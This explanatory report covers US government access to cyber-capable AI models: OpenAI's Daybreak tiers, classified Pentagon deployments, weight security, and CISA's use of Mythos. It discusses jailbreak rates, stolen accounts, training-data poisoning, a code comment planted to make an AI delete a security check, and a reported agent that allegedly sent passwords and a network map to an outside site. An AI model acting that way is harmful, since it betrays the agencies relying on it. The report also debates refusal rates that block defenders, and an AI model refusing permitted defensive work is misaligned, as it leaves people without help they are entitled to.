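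Approved users may test systems they own, operate or have explicit permission to test. They can't resell their access or share it with outsiders. A national cyber agency could therefore use Daybreak to test a hospital's network with the hospital's permission, but couldn't share its access with the hospital.

Several rules make stolen accounts harder to use. Since September, individual members have had to log in with hardware security keys, which are physical devices, so a stolen password alone is not enough. Organisations approved for GPT-6 Cyber must pass a check of their security set-up, and API requests to the model must come from approved internet addresses.

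OpenAI monitors Daybreak for misuse. Membership does not automatically include zero data retention, under which OpenAI does not store a customer's requests. Customers with zero data retention who want GPT-6 Cyber through the API must also set up Private Safety Processing. The name suggests that some automated checking continues even when OpenAI keeps no ordinary record. OpenAI does not specify in its Daybreak guidance how long it keeps other customers' requests. Customers can opt out of having OpenAI train its models on their Daybreak use, according to a CyberScoop report cited by The Vanguard USA.

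### ChatGPT for government

In August 2026, OpenAI made its GPT-5.6 models available for government work through ChatGPT Enterprise, its service for large organisations (Kelley, 2026, *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use*). The service has FedRAMP authorisation. Only weeks earlier, OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

In September 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for the whole federal government, announced a new agreement with OpenAI that runs from 1 October 2026 to the end of 2028. A year earlier, it had arranged for federal agencies to get ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 per agency (GSA, 2025). Under the new agreement, agencies don't pay the usual licence fee of $15 per user per month, they get a 50% discount on usage, and there is no minimum order, according to OpenAI's *Expanding AI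 access and cyber defense* (2026). State, local and tribal governments get the same offer, so it covers a workforce of about 23 million people.

Because agencies pay by use, the service is cheap to try, but scanning a lot of code costs more. GPT-6.2 Astra's standard price is $8 per million tokens it reads and $40 per million it writes. An agency that had it read 100 million tokens of code and write 5 million tokens of findings would pay $1,000 at the standard price, or $500 with the full discount.

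The agreement also promises every verified government entity half-price access to Daybreak Blue, with training. Government defenders can apply for Red, but at the standard price. This limits the offer's value, because Blue alone no longer reduces refusals on OpenAI's strongest models. A city's security team that wants GPT-6.2 Astra to help confirm that a flaw is exploitable must apply for Red and, if approved, pay twice as much per token as it would for the same model with its standard safeguards.

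### Authorised hosting and model behaviour

FedRAMP authorisation covers the cloud service that hosts a model, so it doesn't establish whether the model will write an exploit on request or act outside its task.

OpenAI assesses the models' behaviour and dangerous abilities itself, under its Preparedness Framework. The Next Web's *OpenAI paused a model over cyber risk on Friday* pointed out that this framework governs how capable a model is, not who gets to use it. OpenAI decides on users separately, when it vets applicants for Daybreak.

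OpenAI gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK's AI Security Institute so that they could test its abilities and safeguards. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can detect high-severity security flaws* reports that Astra went through a voluntary White House review, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said afterwards that officials had not asked for changes to its safeguards. This is the company's account, and it does not show that the government formally approved the model.

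Agencies that buy under the new agreement need to distinguish where a model is hosted from how it behaves. GSA announced that the discount covers models "including those in FedRAMP-authorized environments", which implies that agencies can also buy models hosted elsewhere. GSA and OpenAI did not specify in their announcements whether Daybreak's looser settings work inside an authorised environment, so an agency that wants to use them to check sensitive source code would have to ask.

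### Blocked defenders and stolen accounts

Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many cyber defenders have met high refusal rates across frontier models. Refusals do the most harm during an attack, when there is little time to find another tool. In Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*, Alex Goller of the security company Illumio claimed that responders to the Hugging Face break-in had been unable to use frontier models. He thought Blue would fix this.

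Attackers can avoid refusals by downloading an open-weight model and removing its safeguards. Some security researchers told TechCrunch that Blue's limits therefore put them at a disadvantage. Their argument is strongest for work that open models already do well, which may include exploiting published flaws. It is weaker for finding unknown flaws in well-protected systems, because an attacker with a permissive Astra could do things that open models might not be able to do.

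A model that refuses fewer requests can save defenders a lot of time. SpecterOps, a security company with early access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, reported that the model took less than a day to finish work that earlier models had failed to resolve after weeks of intermittent effort. But this is one customer's account, and OpenAI published it in its own announcement.

The case for tight refusals is that OpenAI can't be sure who is using an account, even after vetting its owner. In August it published an example in which a user asks for a program that bypasses the protection on Keychain, the password store on Apple computers, and decrypts Chrome's cookies. A red team might need this to imitate an intruder, but stolen cookies can also let a thief into accounts where the victim is still logged in. GPT-5.6-Cyber was the only one of the four versions OpenAI compared that complied. Someone who took over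 an account with access to it would have a model that completes 95% of advanced requests, rather than 1.5%.

OpenAI has good reason to worry about unauthorised access, because outsiders got into Mythos Preview within weeks of its release. Hardware keys and approved internet addresses should stop many thieves, but they do much less against an employee who misuses their own account or an intruder who already controls a computer on the agency's network.

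In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, Astra failed to refuse 8.5% of requests, compared with 41% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and the classifiers may catch some of the requests that Astra doesn't refuse. But neither *Path to Astra* nor the Daybreak guidance includes the share of legitimate requests that Astra blocks, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much defensive work the stricter refusals prevent.

Offering Blue to every verified government entity seems reasonable on this evidence, even though some small offices will protect their accounts badly. On the August test, Blue gave users hardly any more help with advanced attacks, so someone who stole an account would gain little beyond help with simpler tasks. Red carries much more risk. An agency has a good case for using Red if its staff need to prove that flaws are exploitable, but it should also be able to keep outsiders out of its accounts and notice when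 its own testers exceed their permission.

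## Frontier models on the Pentagon's classified networks

The ChatGPT service that OpenAI sells to agencies under FedRAMP handles only unclassified data. On 1 May 2026, the Pentagon announced separate agreements with eight companies for its classified networks. The official release from the War Department, the administration's name for the Defense Department, lists SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. All eight are to help deploy their AI on networks at Impact Level 6, which covers information up to Secret, and at Impact Level 7. DISA's published scale stops at level 6, but Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) describes level 7 as a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems.

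Of the eight companies, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which makes Grok, have their own frontier models, while Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle mainly supply cloud services. Nvidia makes chips, and both it and the start-up Reflection make open models, according to Newsmax's *Pentagon Makes Deals With 7 Tech Firms for AI on Classified Systems* (2026). Open models are the easiest to put on an isolated network, because the government can download the weights and run them without the developer's help.

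On the day of the announcement, some companies had contracts and others were still settling the details. The Pentagon gave no dates or prices, and DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026) could not establish which companies already had authorisation. OpenAI had already announced its deal two months earlier. Anthropic, whose Claude Gov models were already on classified networks, was missing from the list because of its dispute with the Pentagon over usage limits.

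By September at least two of the eight companies had models in classified use. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters that about 90% of classified work had moved from Anthropic's models to others (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Users of Maven, Palantir's system for organising military intelligence, were working with newer versions of ChatGPT and Grok. Michael said they liked ChatGPT better than Claude and found Grok faster than both, but he was defending his own decision to switch.

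In its release, the Pentagon promised better data synthesis and faster decisions but did not mention cyber defence or name any restricted cyber model. OpenAI's agreement excludes the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, including the NSA, which would need to sign a new one. Network defenders elsewhere in the Pentagon may therefore have a capable general model on a classified network but nothing like Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6-Cyber.

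### Microsoft's air-gapped GPT-4

Two years earlier, in May 2024, Microsoft had shown that a large model could run without an internet connection by putting a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 on an isolated cloud for US intelligence agencies. According to *Microsoft reveals AI that lives away from the internet for spies* (Manson, 2024), the work took 18 months and included overhauling an AI supercomputer in Iowa. William Chappell, the Microsoft executive in charge, said his team had not been sure how to do it when they started. About 10,000 people could in theory use the system.

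The model was static, meaning it could read files users gave it but did not learn from them. Chappell explained that a model that learned from users' questions might later reveal those questions to someone else.

The service went live before anyone had authorised it for real work, and the intelligence agencies then had to test and accredit it. Microsoft's *Unlocking new possibilities* (2025) announced in January 2025, more than eight months after the launch, that the company's Top Secret cloud could offer OpenAI's models under Intelligence Community Directive 503, the rules by which intelligence agencies approve computer systems. The newest model it named was GPT-4o, which the public had been using since May 2024.

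DISA approved Azure OpenAI Service for Impact Levels 4 and 5 in September 2024. It approved the service for Secret data in February 2025, according to Phillips (2025) in *Azure OpenAI Service now authorized for all U.S. Government data classification levels*.

Microsoft's suggested uses for the Top Secret service included spotting possible vulnerabilities in code for an analyst to review. Agencies have therefore had an approved way to scan classified code with a large model since early 2025, though GPT-4o was far weaker at this than 2026 models.

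### Bringing the weights in

The Pentagon has said little about how it gets a company's model onto these networks. The best public guide is *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (April 2024), which the NSA wrote for defence contractors and owners of national security systems who run AI that somebody else developed.

Putting a model on a classified network starts with moving a very large file. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which fits on a drive smaller than a paperback. Staff can carry the drive in by hand or send the file over a one-way link, whose hardware lets data travel in only one direction.

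Someone could tamper with the model's weights file on its way to the enclave. To detect this, the developer calculates a hash, a short string derived from the whole file, and signs it with a secret digital key. Changing even one weight gives a different hash. Before loading the model, enclave staff recalculate the hash and compare it with the signed one. They need to check the software that runs the model the same way, because some file formats for weights can hide a program that starts when the file loads.

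A matching hash proves only that the file is the one the developer signed. The hash would still match if an attacker had poisoned the training data so that the model overlooks a certain kind of flaw. This is one reason to test the model's behaviour as well. CyberTalk's summary of the NSA's advice lists thorough validation before and after deployment. More recent NSA guidance covers the whole supply chain, from training data to hardware and outside services, according to Digital Watch's *NSA warns of AI supply chain risks in new cybersecurity guidance*.

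The other danger is theft of a restricted model's weights. A thief could run the model without any classifiers and retrain it to stop refusing requests. NSA's *Deploying AI Systems Securely* recommends encrypting stored weights, outputs and logs, and keeping the keys in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device designed to stop anyone copying them. A stolen drive is then useless without the keys. But the servers have to decrypt the weights to run the model, so encryption in storage does not stop an administrator who can read a running server's memory from copying the weights.

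Every enclave adds another copy of the weights to protect. This doesn't necessarily make theft more likely overall, because a guarded building with no internet connection may be harder to steal from than the company's own data centre.

An attacker can also copy much of a model's ability without access to its weights. This is done through distillation, in which someone sends the model many requests and trains another model on the answers. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) reports that a presidential memorandum signed in June directs senior officials to work with companies to counter both theft and copying. In an enclave, distillation would require an insider who could collect answers in bulk and smuggle them out, so limiting the number of requests helps.

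### The machines inside

Large models run on accelerators, which are chips built for AI calculations. Running one copy of a one-terabyte model takes at least six accelerators with 192 gigabytes of memory each, plus memory for the text it is processing. Serving thousands of people takes many more. A commercial service can move work to another data centre when it is busy, but an enclave has only its own machines, so a long code scan may have to wait behind other work.

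The government evidently expects to need more computing capacity. The White House's *Fact Sheet* on the June memorandum calls for a new generation of high-security computing facilities to run future AI systems at scale.

Physical access creates its own risks. A technician might plug in a device that copies data, or an eavesdropper might pick up the faint signals that electronics give off. Operators can disable ports and wireless functions they don't need, shield the room and restrict who enters it.

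### Getting permission to run it

The whole system then needs an authorisation to operate, which is meant to catch problems that checks on individual parts miss, such as a badly configured login on a server that holds a well-encrypted model.

Putting a model on a Pentagon network also takes time, even for unclassified work. In June 2026 OpenAI expected ChatGPT to reach GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI portal for unclassified data, in early July (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says*). It arrived on 31 August, after what Tucker (2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*) described as months of security testing. ChatGPT and Grok both cleared Impact Level 5 for the portal (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*), but that approval does not extend to the classified networks.

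The Pentagon is still working out how commercial AI and cloud providers can get authorisation, network access and accounts in classified environments. On 27 October, nearly six months after the eight agreements, Michael asked an advisory board to study the question, which can take up to a year. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Orders Review of Commercial AI, Cloud on Classified Networks* reports that the board will also look at physical facilities, how vendors reach customer data, and whether several military departments could share one authorisation. If they don't, a company may have to submit much of the same evidence for the same model several times.

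### Who may ask, and what the model may read

A person may read a secret document only if they have a security clearance and a need to know, meaning that their work requires the document. A cleared analyst might be allowed to read a logistics system's code but not a missile's.

The enclave first has to verify each user's identity. The NSA recommends phishing-resistant logins, such as smart cards. Need-to-know is harder to enforce, because users can easily get around instructions telling a model to keep a secret from them. It is safer to check permissions before the model sees any data. Microsoft lets agencies connect its models to their own data, using software that finds relevant documents and adds them to the user's request. If that software searches only the files the user may open, the model has no other files to reveal.

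An agency that trained the model on its secret files would lose this protection. Any user might be able to extract those files from the model, so the agency would have to limit that copy to people with permission to read all the training data.

Even with perfect permissions, a model's answer can be more sensitive than the documents behind it. In MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*, Garrett Lee of the technology company Broadcom gave the example of a model with access to maintenance schedules, supply records and deployment plans. It could work out which units will be least ready to fight in the next 60 days, although none of the documents contains that information. Code scanning has the same problem, because a list of all the exploitable flaws in a weapon system is more dangerous than most of the code it came from.

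### Moving data between levels

Information can move fairly easily from a less secret network to a more secret one, as long as staff check it for malicious software. Moving it the other way is much harder, because someone has to be sure that it contains nothing secret. A filter can look for classification markings and known code words, but a model's summary may express a classified fact in new words, so human review is hard to avoid.

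Cloud companies offer tools for transferring data, but officials still have to decide which data may leave. Microsoft's Azure Data Transfer, for example, has provisional Pentagon authorisation at level 6, according to D365 Hub, a site that collects Microsoft announcements.

Software that moves from unclassified to classified networks can carry a threat with it. In October 2026 WIRED reported that a contractor had connected an unclassified Pentagon system to a personal account for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The Vanguard USA's *Contractor's Claude agent ran on a DOD network, WIRED says* (2026) relays the account of WIRED's unnamed sources, who said that the contractor gave the agent login credentials with administrative access and that it ran for two months. It apparently sent passwords and a map of the network to an outside website. Accenture, the contractor's employer, says that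 an independent investigation found the allegations without merit.

On an air-gapped network the agent could not have reached an outside website, though it would still have had administrative access. Jake Williams, a former NSA hacker, warned that code could behave normally on the unclassified network, where the Pentagon often tests tools first, and then do something malicious on a classified one. Checking that a file has not changed since its test would not reveal this.

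### Updates and logs

Every new version of the model, new classifier and fix to the software that runs them has to go through the same transfer, checks and testing, and often a new authorisation. Agencies can save some effort by testing in a less secret environment first. Microsoft presents this as an advantage of offering similar tools at every level, according to C# Corner's *Microsoft Advances AI Capabilities in Azure for U.S. Government*.

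Replacing a model with a competitor's takes longer. About six months after the Pentagon ordered its staff to stop using Anthropic's products, roughly a tenth of the classified work still depended on them, going by Michael's figure of 90%. Claude was slow to remove from Maven because Palantir had built it in so deeply, according to a BBC report relayed by Ubiratã Online's *Pentagon encerra uso de ferramentas de IA da Anthropic*. An agency that wants the best available model each year would benefit from keeping its software independent of any one model.

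Logs are the main defence against insiders with authorised access. A useful log records each user's requests, the model's responses, the files it opened and the commands it ran. Software can then raise an alert if, say, an analyst who normally scans one program starts asking for exploits against another. Operators need to store the logs where the people recorded in them can't alter them, and to protect them as carefully as the secrets they contain. Someone with a clearance also has to read the alerts.

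### One scan from start to finish

Suppose an analyst has to check the code of a Secret-level logistics program before its next release. The code is in a repository, which stores the program's files and the history of every change.

The analyst logs in with a smart card. The system confirms that she has a Secret clearance and belongs to the logistics project, then copies the repository into a sandbox, a closed-off area where programs can run without affecting anything else. The model works only on the copy. Someone may have planted text in the code, such as a comment telling any AI that reads it to delete a security check. A model that followed the instruction could damage only the copy, though it might still write a misleading report.

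If the program has two million lines, at about ten tokens a line, it comes to 20 million tokens. The model can't take in that much at once, so the scanning tool divides the code into parts and has the model trace how outside data moves through each one. In one part, the program receives a message whose first field gives its length, and copies that many bytes into a 256-byte buffer without any check on the length. A message with a stated length of 4,000 bytes would overwrite the memory next to the buffer, and a skilled attacker might use this to take control of the program.

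To check whether the flaw is real, the analyst asks the model for a test message. The model writes one and sends it to the program in the sandbox, and the program crashes. She then asks for a full exploit to find out how urgent the repair is. The model's refusal training may block this request, as may a classifier if the enclave has one. On its own service, a company could loosen the classifier for her account the same day. In the enclave, she may have to wait for a new version or ask a specialist to write the exploit by hand.

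Either way, the crash justifies a fix. The model drafts one that rejects messages over 256 bytes, runs the test again and gets no crash. A developer reviews the change and adds it to the real repository. The report stays at Secret or goes higher, since it describes a way into a military system.

If the faulty code came from an open-source library that thousands of civilian systems also use, the library's developers need to know, but the report can't leave the enclave until an official has reviewed it. It may be quicker for a colleague to scan the public library on an unclassified network and report the flaw from there. The agency would have to make sure that the way the colleague chose the library didn't reveal what the secret program contains.

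Very little public evidence shows how much time such work saves on classified networks. Captain Ryan Hetrick, who leads the Pentagon's generative AI task force, said that an agent his team built with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division cut one cyber task from 100 hours to 15. MeriTalk's account of his remarks does not include what the task was or how highly classified the data were, and Hetrick was assessing a tool his own team had built.

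### What each party can see and change

The analyst's experience depends heavily on who controls each part of the system. In a company-run service, the model's maker controls nearly everything, and in an air-gapped enclave, the agency does. Contracts vary, but the usual division is as follows.

| | Company-run service | Government cloud | Air-gapped enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's maker | Can see requests and answers, subject to its retention rules. Can change the model and its safeguards at any time. | Sees only what the contract allows. Supplies new versions and may run its own safeguards. | Sees nothing live unless its cleared staff work inside. Can offer updates but can't install them from outside. |
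| Cloud operator | Sees the load on its servers. Controls the machines but not the model. | Sees system logs and runs the machines. Often installs the model and filters too. | Runs the machines with cleared staff, if the agency hires an operator. Installs what the agency admits. |
| Agency | Sees its own requests and answers. Can change its instructions and list of users. | Also sees audit logs. Can change data connections and any settings the operator offers. | Can see all logs. Can decide on every change, and can alter the weights if it holds them and its contract permits. |

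Microsoft's Top Secret service combines features of the last two columns, since a commercial operator runs it on an isolated network. Microsoft promises that requests and answers stay inside that cloud and are not available to OpenAI. An agency can train its own version of a model there or bring in another one. If an analyst used the service to plan an unauthorised cyberattack, OpenAI could not detect it, and Microsoft and the agency would be responsible for catching it.

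### The price of isolation

The agency can't send secret code to a public service, so without a model in an isolated enclave, it often couldn't use one at all. But isolation weakens several of the protections that companies rely on when they release a powerful cyber model.

Running a model on a classified network weakens misuse monitoring most. On its own service, a company can compare a suspicious pattern with what it has seen from other customers. A monitoring team inside one enclave sees only that enclave, and it may have no one who knows the model well. But the team knows things the company doesn't, including what each analyst is supposed to be working on and whether a claimed authorisation is genuine. That knowledge could be more useful than the company's experience for catching a misbehaving employee.

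Classifier fixes also reach enclaves late. A company can update its own service the same day it learns of a new jailbreak, but a classifier in an enclave stays vulnerable until someone brings in the updated version. The consequences are less serious than on a public service because the users are few, cleared and identified, but they get worse if an intruder or a careless contractor gains one of those accounts.

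The last drawback is that the model is older. An older model is probably less of a handicap for finding flaws than for proving that they are exploitable, where the strongest models have their main advantage. A year's delay would still hurt, because defenders of a classified network have to plan for attackers who use the newest model they can get.

Agencies can reduce this problem by deciding which code has to stay inside. Classified systems run a lot of commercial and open-source software whose code isn't secret, so defenders can scan it outside with the newest models and then bring in the patches. They can use the enclave's older model mainly for the code that only the agency has. Some of the worst flaws arise from how the parts fit together, so defenders would still need to check that inside.

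Some of the benefits of AI also depend on connections that secure networks restrict. An official told Vincent in September that 20 minutes with Claude at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems, though that is one person's estimate. Even GenAI.mil, which is unclassified, had no API access, so the official couldn't build agents. The code scan described above needs this kind of connection between the model and the tools that run its tests.

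### Keeping safeguards inside the walls

OpenAI claims it can keep control of its safeguards on classified networks. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a cloud-only deployment with safeguards, including classifiers, that the company runs and updates. Engineers with security clearances help the government use the models, and cleared safety researchers are "in the loop". OpenAI says it will not supply models without guardrails or safety training, and that it can end the contract if the government breaks the terms. It repeated its limits on military use in a July statement of principles, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

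Cleared staff are a sensible answer to the loss of outside monitoring, because they can examine an incident without taking logs off the classified network. Their effectiveness depends on how many there are, whether they see all the traffic or only what officials show them, and whether they can warn colleagues outside about a new jailbreak. OpenAI's account doesn't include these details. A "cloud-only" deployment may still be isolated, since a Secret cloud may have no outside connection. If so, OpenAI would have to bring in each classifier update like any other software.

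OpenAI contrasts its approach with that of other laboratories, which it says have reduced their guardrails for national security customers and relied mainly on usage policies. It offered no evidence for the comparison and was competing with those laboratories for the same work.

Google reportedly accepted much looser terms. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) relays a report by The Information that Google agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request. According to Fortune (2026), Alex Turner, a Google DeepMind research scientist who opposed the deal, wrote that Google can't veto how the government uses its models. Google's terms could be more convenient for the analyst in the example, because her agency could have Google loosen a filter that blocked her exploit. But officials could also have Google remove a filter that was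 there for good reason.

OpenAI's control may also be weaker than it sounds. Under the June memorandum, agencies must ensure that no company can, without prior approval, disable, degrade or modify an AI system that the military depends on. Tightening a classifier changes what the system will do, so OpenAI might need approval before correcting one. Approving urgent security fixes in advance would solve much of this problem, but the White House does not mention such an arrangement in its summary.

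Microsoft's content safety service, which screens a model's inputs and outputs, is already authorised in both its Secret and Top Secret clouds, where agencies can also use Microsoft's access controls and auditing. Microsoft did not claim in either of its 2025 announcements that the service recognises advanced cyber attacks, so an agency with a model like Mythos 5 would presumably need a more specialised filter.

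Hardware-protected computing could secure both the weights and the safeguards. Some recent accelerators keep a model encrypted in memory and decrypt it only inside the chip, so that even an administrator can't copy it. They can also produce a signed statement of which software they are running. A developer could make the decryption key work only on machines that run an approved classifier, which would keep the safeguard in place without sending any secrets to the company. The agency would have to trust the chip's maker, and it could not switch off a faulty classifier in an emergency unless the contract provided a way to do so. Neither OpenAI nor Microsoft lists this protection in its account of classified deployments, so for now it is better treated as a proposal. The NSA's more modest advice is to lock encryption keys in a hardware security module, which agencies can already buy.

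## The plan for a modified Mythos in US civilian agencies

Civilian agencies such as the Treasury and the Department of Energy do much of their work on unclassified networks, so they could have used Mythos without first building an air-gapped enclave, but they lacked permission. In February 2026, President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products because of the company's dispute with the Pentagon. A court blocked the ban in March, but when Anthropic announced Mythos in April, agencies still asked the White House whether they could use it.

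The Treasury wanted to search its own software for flaws. The Treasury and the Department of Energy also help protect the banks and the electric grid. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) explained that Mythos could help them find where companies and local governments were vulnerable. An administration official told Axios that every agency except the Pentagon wanted Anthropic's models.

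### The e-mail of 14 April

Gregory Barbaccia, then the federal chief information officer, replied on 14 April in an e-mail to the technology and cybersecurity chiefs of the Cabinet departments, with the subject "Mythos Model Access". He worked at the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and technology. Bloomberg first reported the story, and The Straits Times carried it as *US government works to give agencies use of Anthropic’s powerful Mythos AI*.

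Barbaccia wrote that OMB was working with model providers, other companies and the intelligence community on safeguards before "potentially releasing a modified version of the model to agencies". He told the officials to expect more information "in the coming weeks". He did not give a date, describe how agencies might use Mythos or promise that any agency would get it.

On Friday 17 April, an OMB spokesperson played down the e-mail. Nextgov/FCW's *OMB’s examination of Mythos is ‘not giving access to anything to agencies’* quotes the spokesperson as saying, "OMB is not giving access to anything to agencies." The spokesperson added that OMB had not changed any policy and had no policy process under way on the issue.

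Barbaccia had said only "potentially", so the denial contradicts some of the headlines more than it contradicts him. However, he had also described continuing work on safeguards, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that OMB had no policy process. The spokesperson may have meant that OMB was not drafting formal rules. But Axios had reported the day before that the White House and Anthropic were discussing terms and that agencies might get access within weeks.

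Barbaccia didn't explain what "modified" meant or who would modify the model. Retrained weights, an added classifier or a copy in a government cloud would all fit his wording. Because he wanted safeguards in place first, he may have had in mind a more restricted model than the one Project Glasswing members were using. Tighter restrictions could make sense if many agency employees had accounts, since each additional account could be stolen. But they would make the model less useful to security teams that need working exploits.

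### Conditions proposed by an analyst

Some accounts of the plan list an air-gapped environment, no retraining of the base model and human review of fixes as conditions. These come from Neil Shah, an analyst at the market research firm Counterpoint Research, who was describing what he thought a defensible deployment would need. CSO Online's *White House moves to give federal agencies access to Anthropic’s Claude Mythos* (2026) quoted him on 17 April. Neither Barbaccia nor the OMB spokesperson mentioned any of these conditions in their published remarks.

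None of these safeguards would change how the model behaves. An air gap determines where the model runs, a ban on retraining limits what Anthropic does with the agency's data, and human review is a task for the agency's staff. Review is easy to justify, because a faulty fix can break a system or introduce a new vulnerability. The air gap would have been much harder to arrange, because Anthropic would have had to put the weights of its most closely held model inside government facilities, mostly to scan code that isn't classified. A government cloud with FedRAMP High authorisation would be the more usual place for that work.

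Shah also claimed that the modified version was Anthropic's way of getting around the Pentagon's hostility. CSO Online cites no evidence for this beyond his opinion, and at that point the only public reference to a modified version was in an e-mail from a White House official.

### Who should get the computing capacity

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 29 April that White House officials were drafting guidance to let agencies adopt Mythos despite the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. At meetings with companies that week, officials reviewed possible guidance that could reverse an OMB directive against using Anthropic in government. The White House dismissed anything that did not come directly from the president as speculation.

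Meanwhile, the White House objected to Anthropic's plan to add roughly 70 companies to Glasswing, which then had about 50 members, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*. Officials were concerned about security because the model can exploit software flaws. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, and others also believed that Anthropic had less computing capacity than its competitors, and that more users could leave less of it for the government.

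The concern is plausible, because scanning large programs takes a lot of computing power. Anthropic had signed deals for more capacity with Amazon, Google and Broadcom, but the new machines would take time to come online. However, the report cites only the officials' belief and gives no figures for Anthropic's capacity or the government's use of it.

The government users that White House officials were protecting were then mainly in intelligence, since the National Security Agency had Mythos and most civilian agencies did not. Keeping 70 companies out would therefore have done little for civilian networks in the short run, and some of those companies might have used the model to fix software that agencies rely on. In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations, roughly twice as many as in the plan the White House had opposed. It is unclear whether officials had dropped their objection or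 Anthropic had found the capacity to satisfy them.

### The cyber defence agency without Mythos

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) is the civilian agency that helps other agencies, and operators of infrastructure such as power and water, defend their systems, which made it an obvious candidate for early access. But Axios reported on 21 April that CISA did not have Mythos Preview, although the NSA was using it and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation was reportedly testing it. Anthropic had briefed CISA on what the model could do.

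Axios could not establish whether turmoil at CISA had delayed its access. The agency had lost about a third of its staff since the start of 2025, and the president's budget proposed cutting up to 766 more jobs. CISA had not replaced its chief AI officer, who left in 2025, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026). Nick Andersen, the acting director, joined early White House calls about the new models, but one source told Axios that he had little influence on the response. CISA had recently begun to reverse some of the cuts with a plan to hire more than 300 people.

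In May Anthropic demonstrated Mythos live to members of the House Committee on Homeland Security. CISA, which that committee oversees, still had no access.

### Waiting for the National Cyber Director

Barbaccia had written that agencies would hear more from OMB and from the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House office that coordinates cyber policy. Frazier (2026), in *AI Cyber Risks Are Testing the Office Built to Coordinate Them*, points out that Congress created the director's post to solve a coordination problem, and calls the administration's handling of AI cyber risks "whipsaw". The director, Sean Cairncross, was one of the officials negotiating with Anthropic over civilian access.

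Eight weeks after the e-mail, many agencies were still waiting. Washington Technology's *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* (2026) draws on five unnamed people familiar with the matter. Some chief information officers wanted to know how to use Mythos to scan their systems, and others why they couldn't have it. One of the five said Cairncross's office had imposed a "general prohibition" on further dealings with Anthropic, and that agencies were "arbitrarily blocked" while private companies used the model. Another said nobody had briefed them.

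With no guidance from the White House, Anthropic held its own briefings for chief information officers in early May, so the agencies were learning about the model from the company that hoped to sell it to them. Several officers also asked other companies for help, and worked on installing patches faster and automating repairs, which they would need to do whether or not they got Mythos.

The claim that the White House told agencies too little has decent support. More than one of the five people made it, and a US official repeated part of it a week later. Only one of the five claimed there was a general prohibition. Another said Cairncross's office had in some cases lobbied for wider access, and that agencies differed in how much they wanted the model. Cairncross's office did not respond to the reporters.

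That person cautioned that access would be no "magical silver bullet", because agencies would still have to confirm each reported flaw and decide what to do about it. Guidance could have helped most with this work. A model may find hundreds of possible flaws in a system that three people maintain. Someone has to decide which to fix first, whether to take the system offline in the meantime, and who else may see the list.

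### What CISA did with it

On 11 June, Washington Technology's *White House discussions are weighing giving CISA Mythos access* (2026) described a plan for CISA to use Mythos to scan other agencies' networks on their behalf. It cited three people who knew of the discussions, including a White House official who said access was "imminent".

Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* reported on 17 June that CISA had received the model about a week earlier. Its sources were a US official and a second person, both unnamed. The official said the National Cyber Director had still not set clear parameters for how CISA should use it. CISA had Mythos Preview, the April model, and not the newer Mythos 5, which the government had restricted the previous weekend.

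If one agency scans for all the others, a single trained team can learn which of the model's reports to trust, and a few accounts are easier to protect than hundreds. It would also use less of Anthropic's capacity than letting every agency experiment separately. But the team would have to learn unfamiliar systems one after another, and CISA was short of staff. The team would also build up a list of weaknesses across the whole government that would be a prime target for foreign intelligence services. The plan looks sensible for small agencies with hardly any security staff, but less so for a department that knows its own code and could do the scanning itself.

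Three people familiar with the work told Reuters that by July CISA was using Mythos to look for bugs in government code repositories (carried in NDTV's *US Cybersecurity Agency Uses Anthropic AI Model To Audit Government Software*). One said that CISA's Attack Surface Evaluation team, which assesses security and runs hacking exercises across government, was responsible for the scanning. Two said the audits had already found many vulnerabilities.

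Three sources make it fairly likely that the scanning took place, but the results are much less certain. Reuters could not establish how much code the team had covered, what kinds of bugs it had found or how serious they were. It is also not known how many of the reports the team had confirmed or how many flaws had been fixed. A "large number" could mean a dozen ways into an important system or a thousand minor errors. CISA and Anthropic did not comment.

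The work also differed from the plan described in June, which was to look for weaknesses in agencies' networks, including weaknesses visible from the internet. An external scan shows what an intruder could reach, whatever software is running. Reading a repository can reveal flaws that no external scan would find, but only in programs whose source code the government holds.

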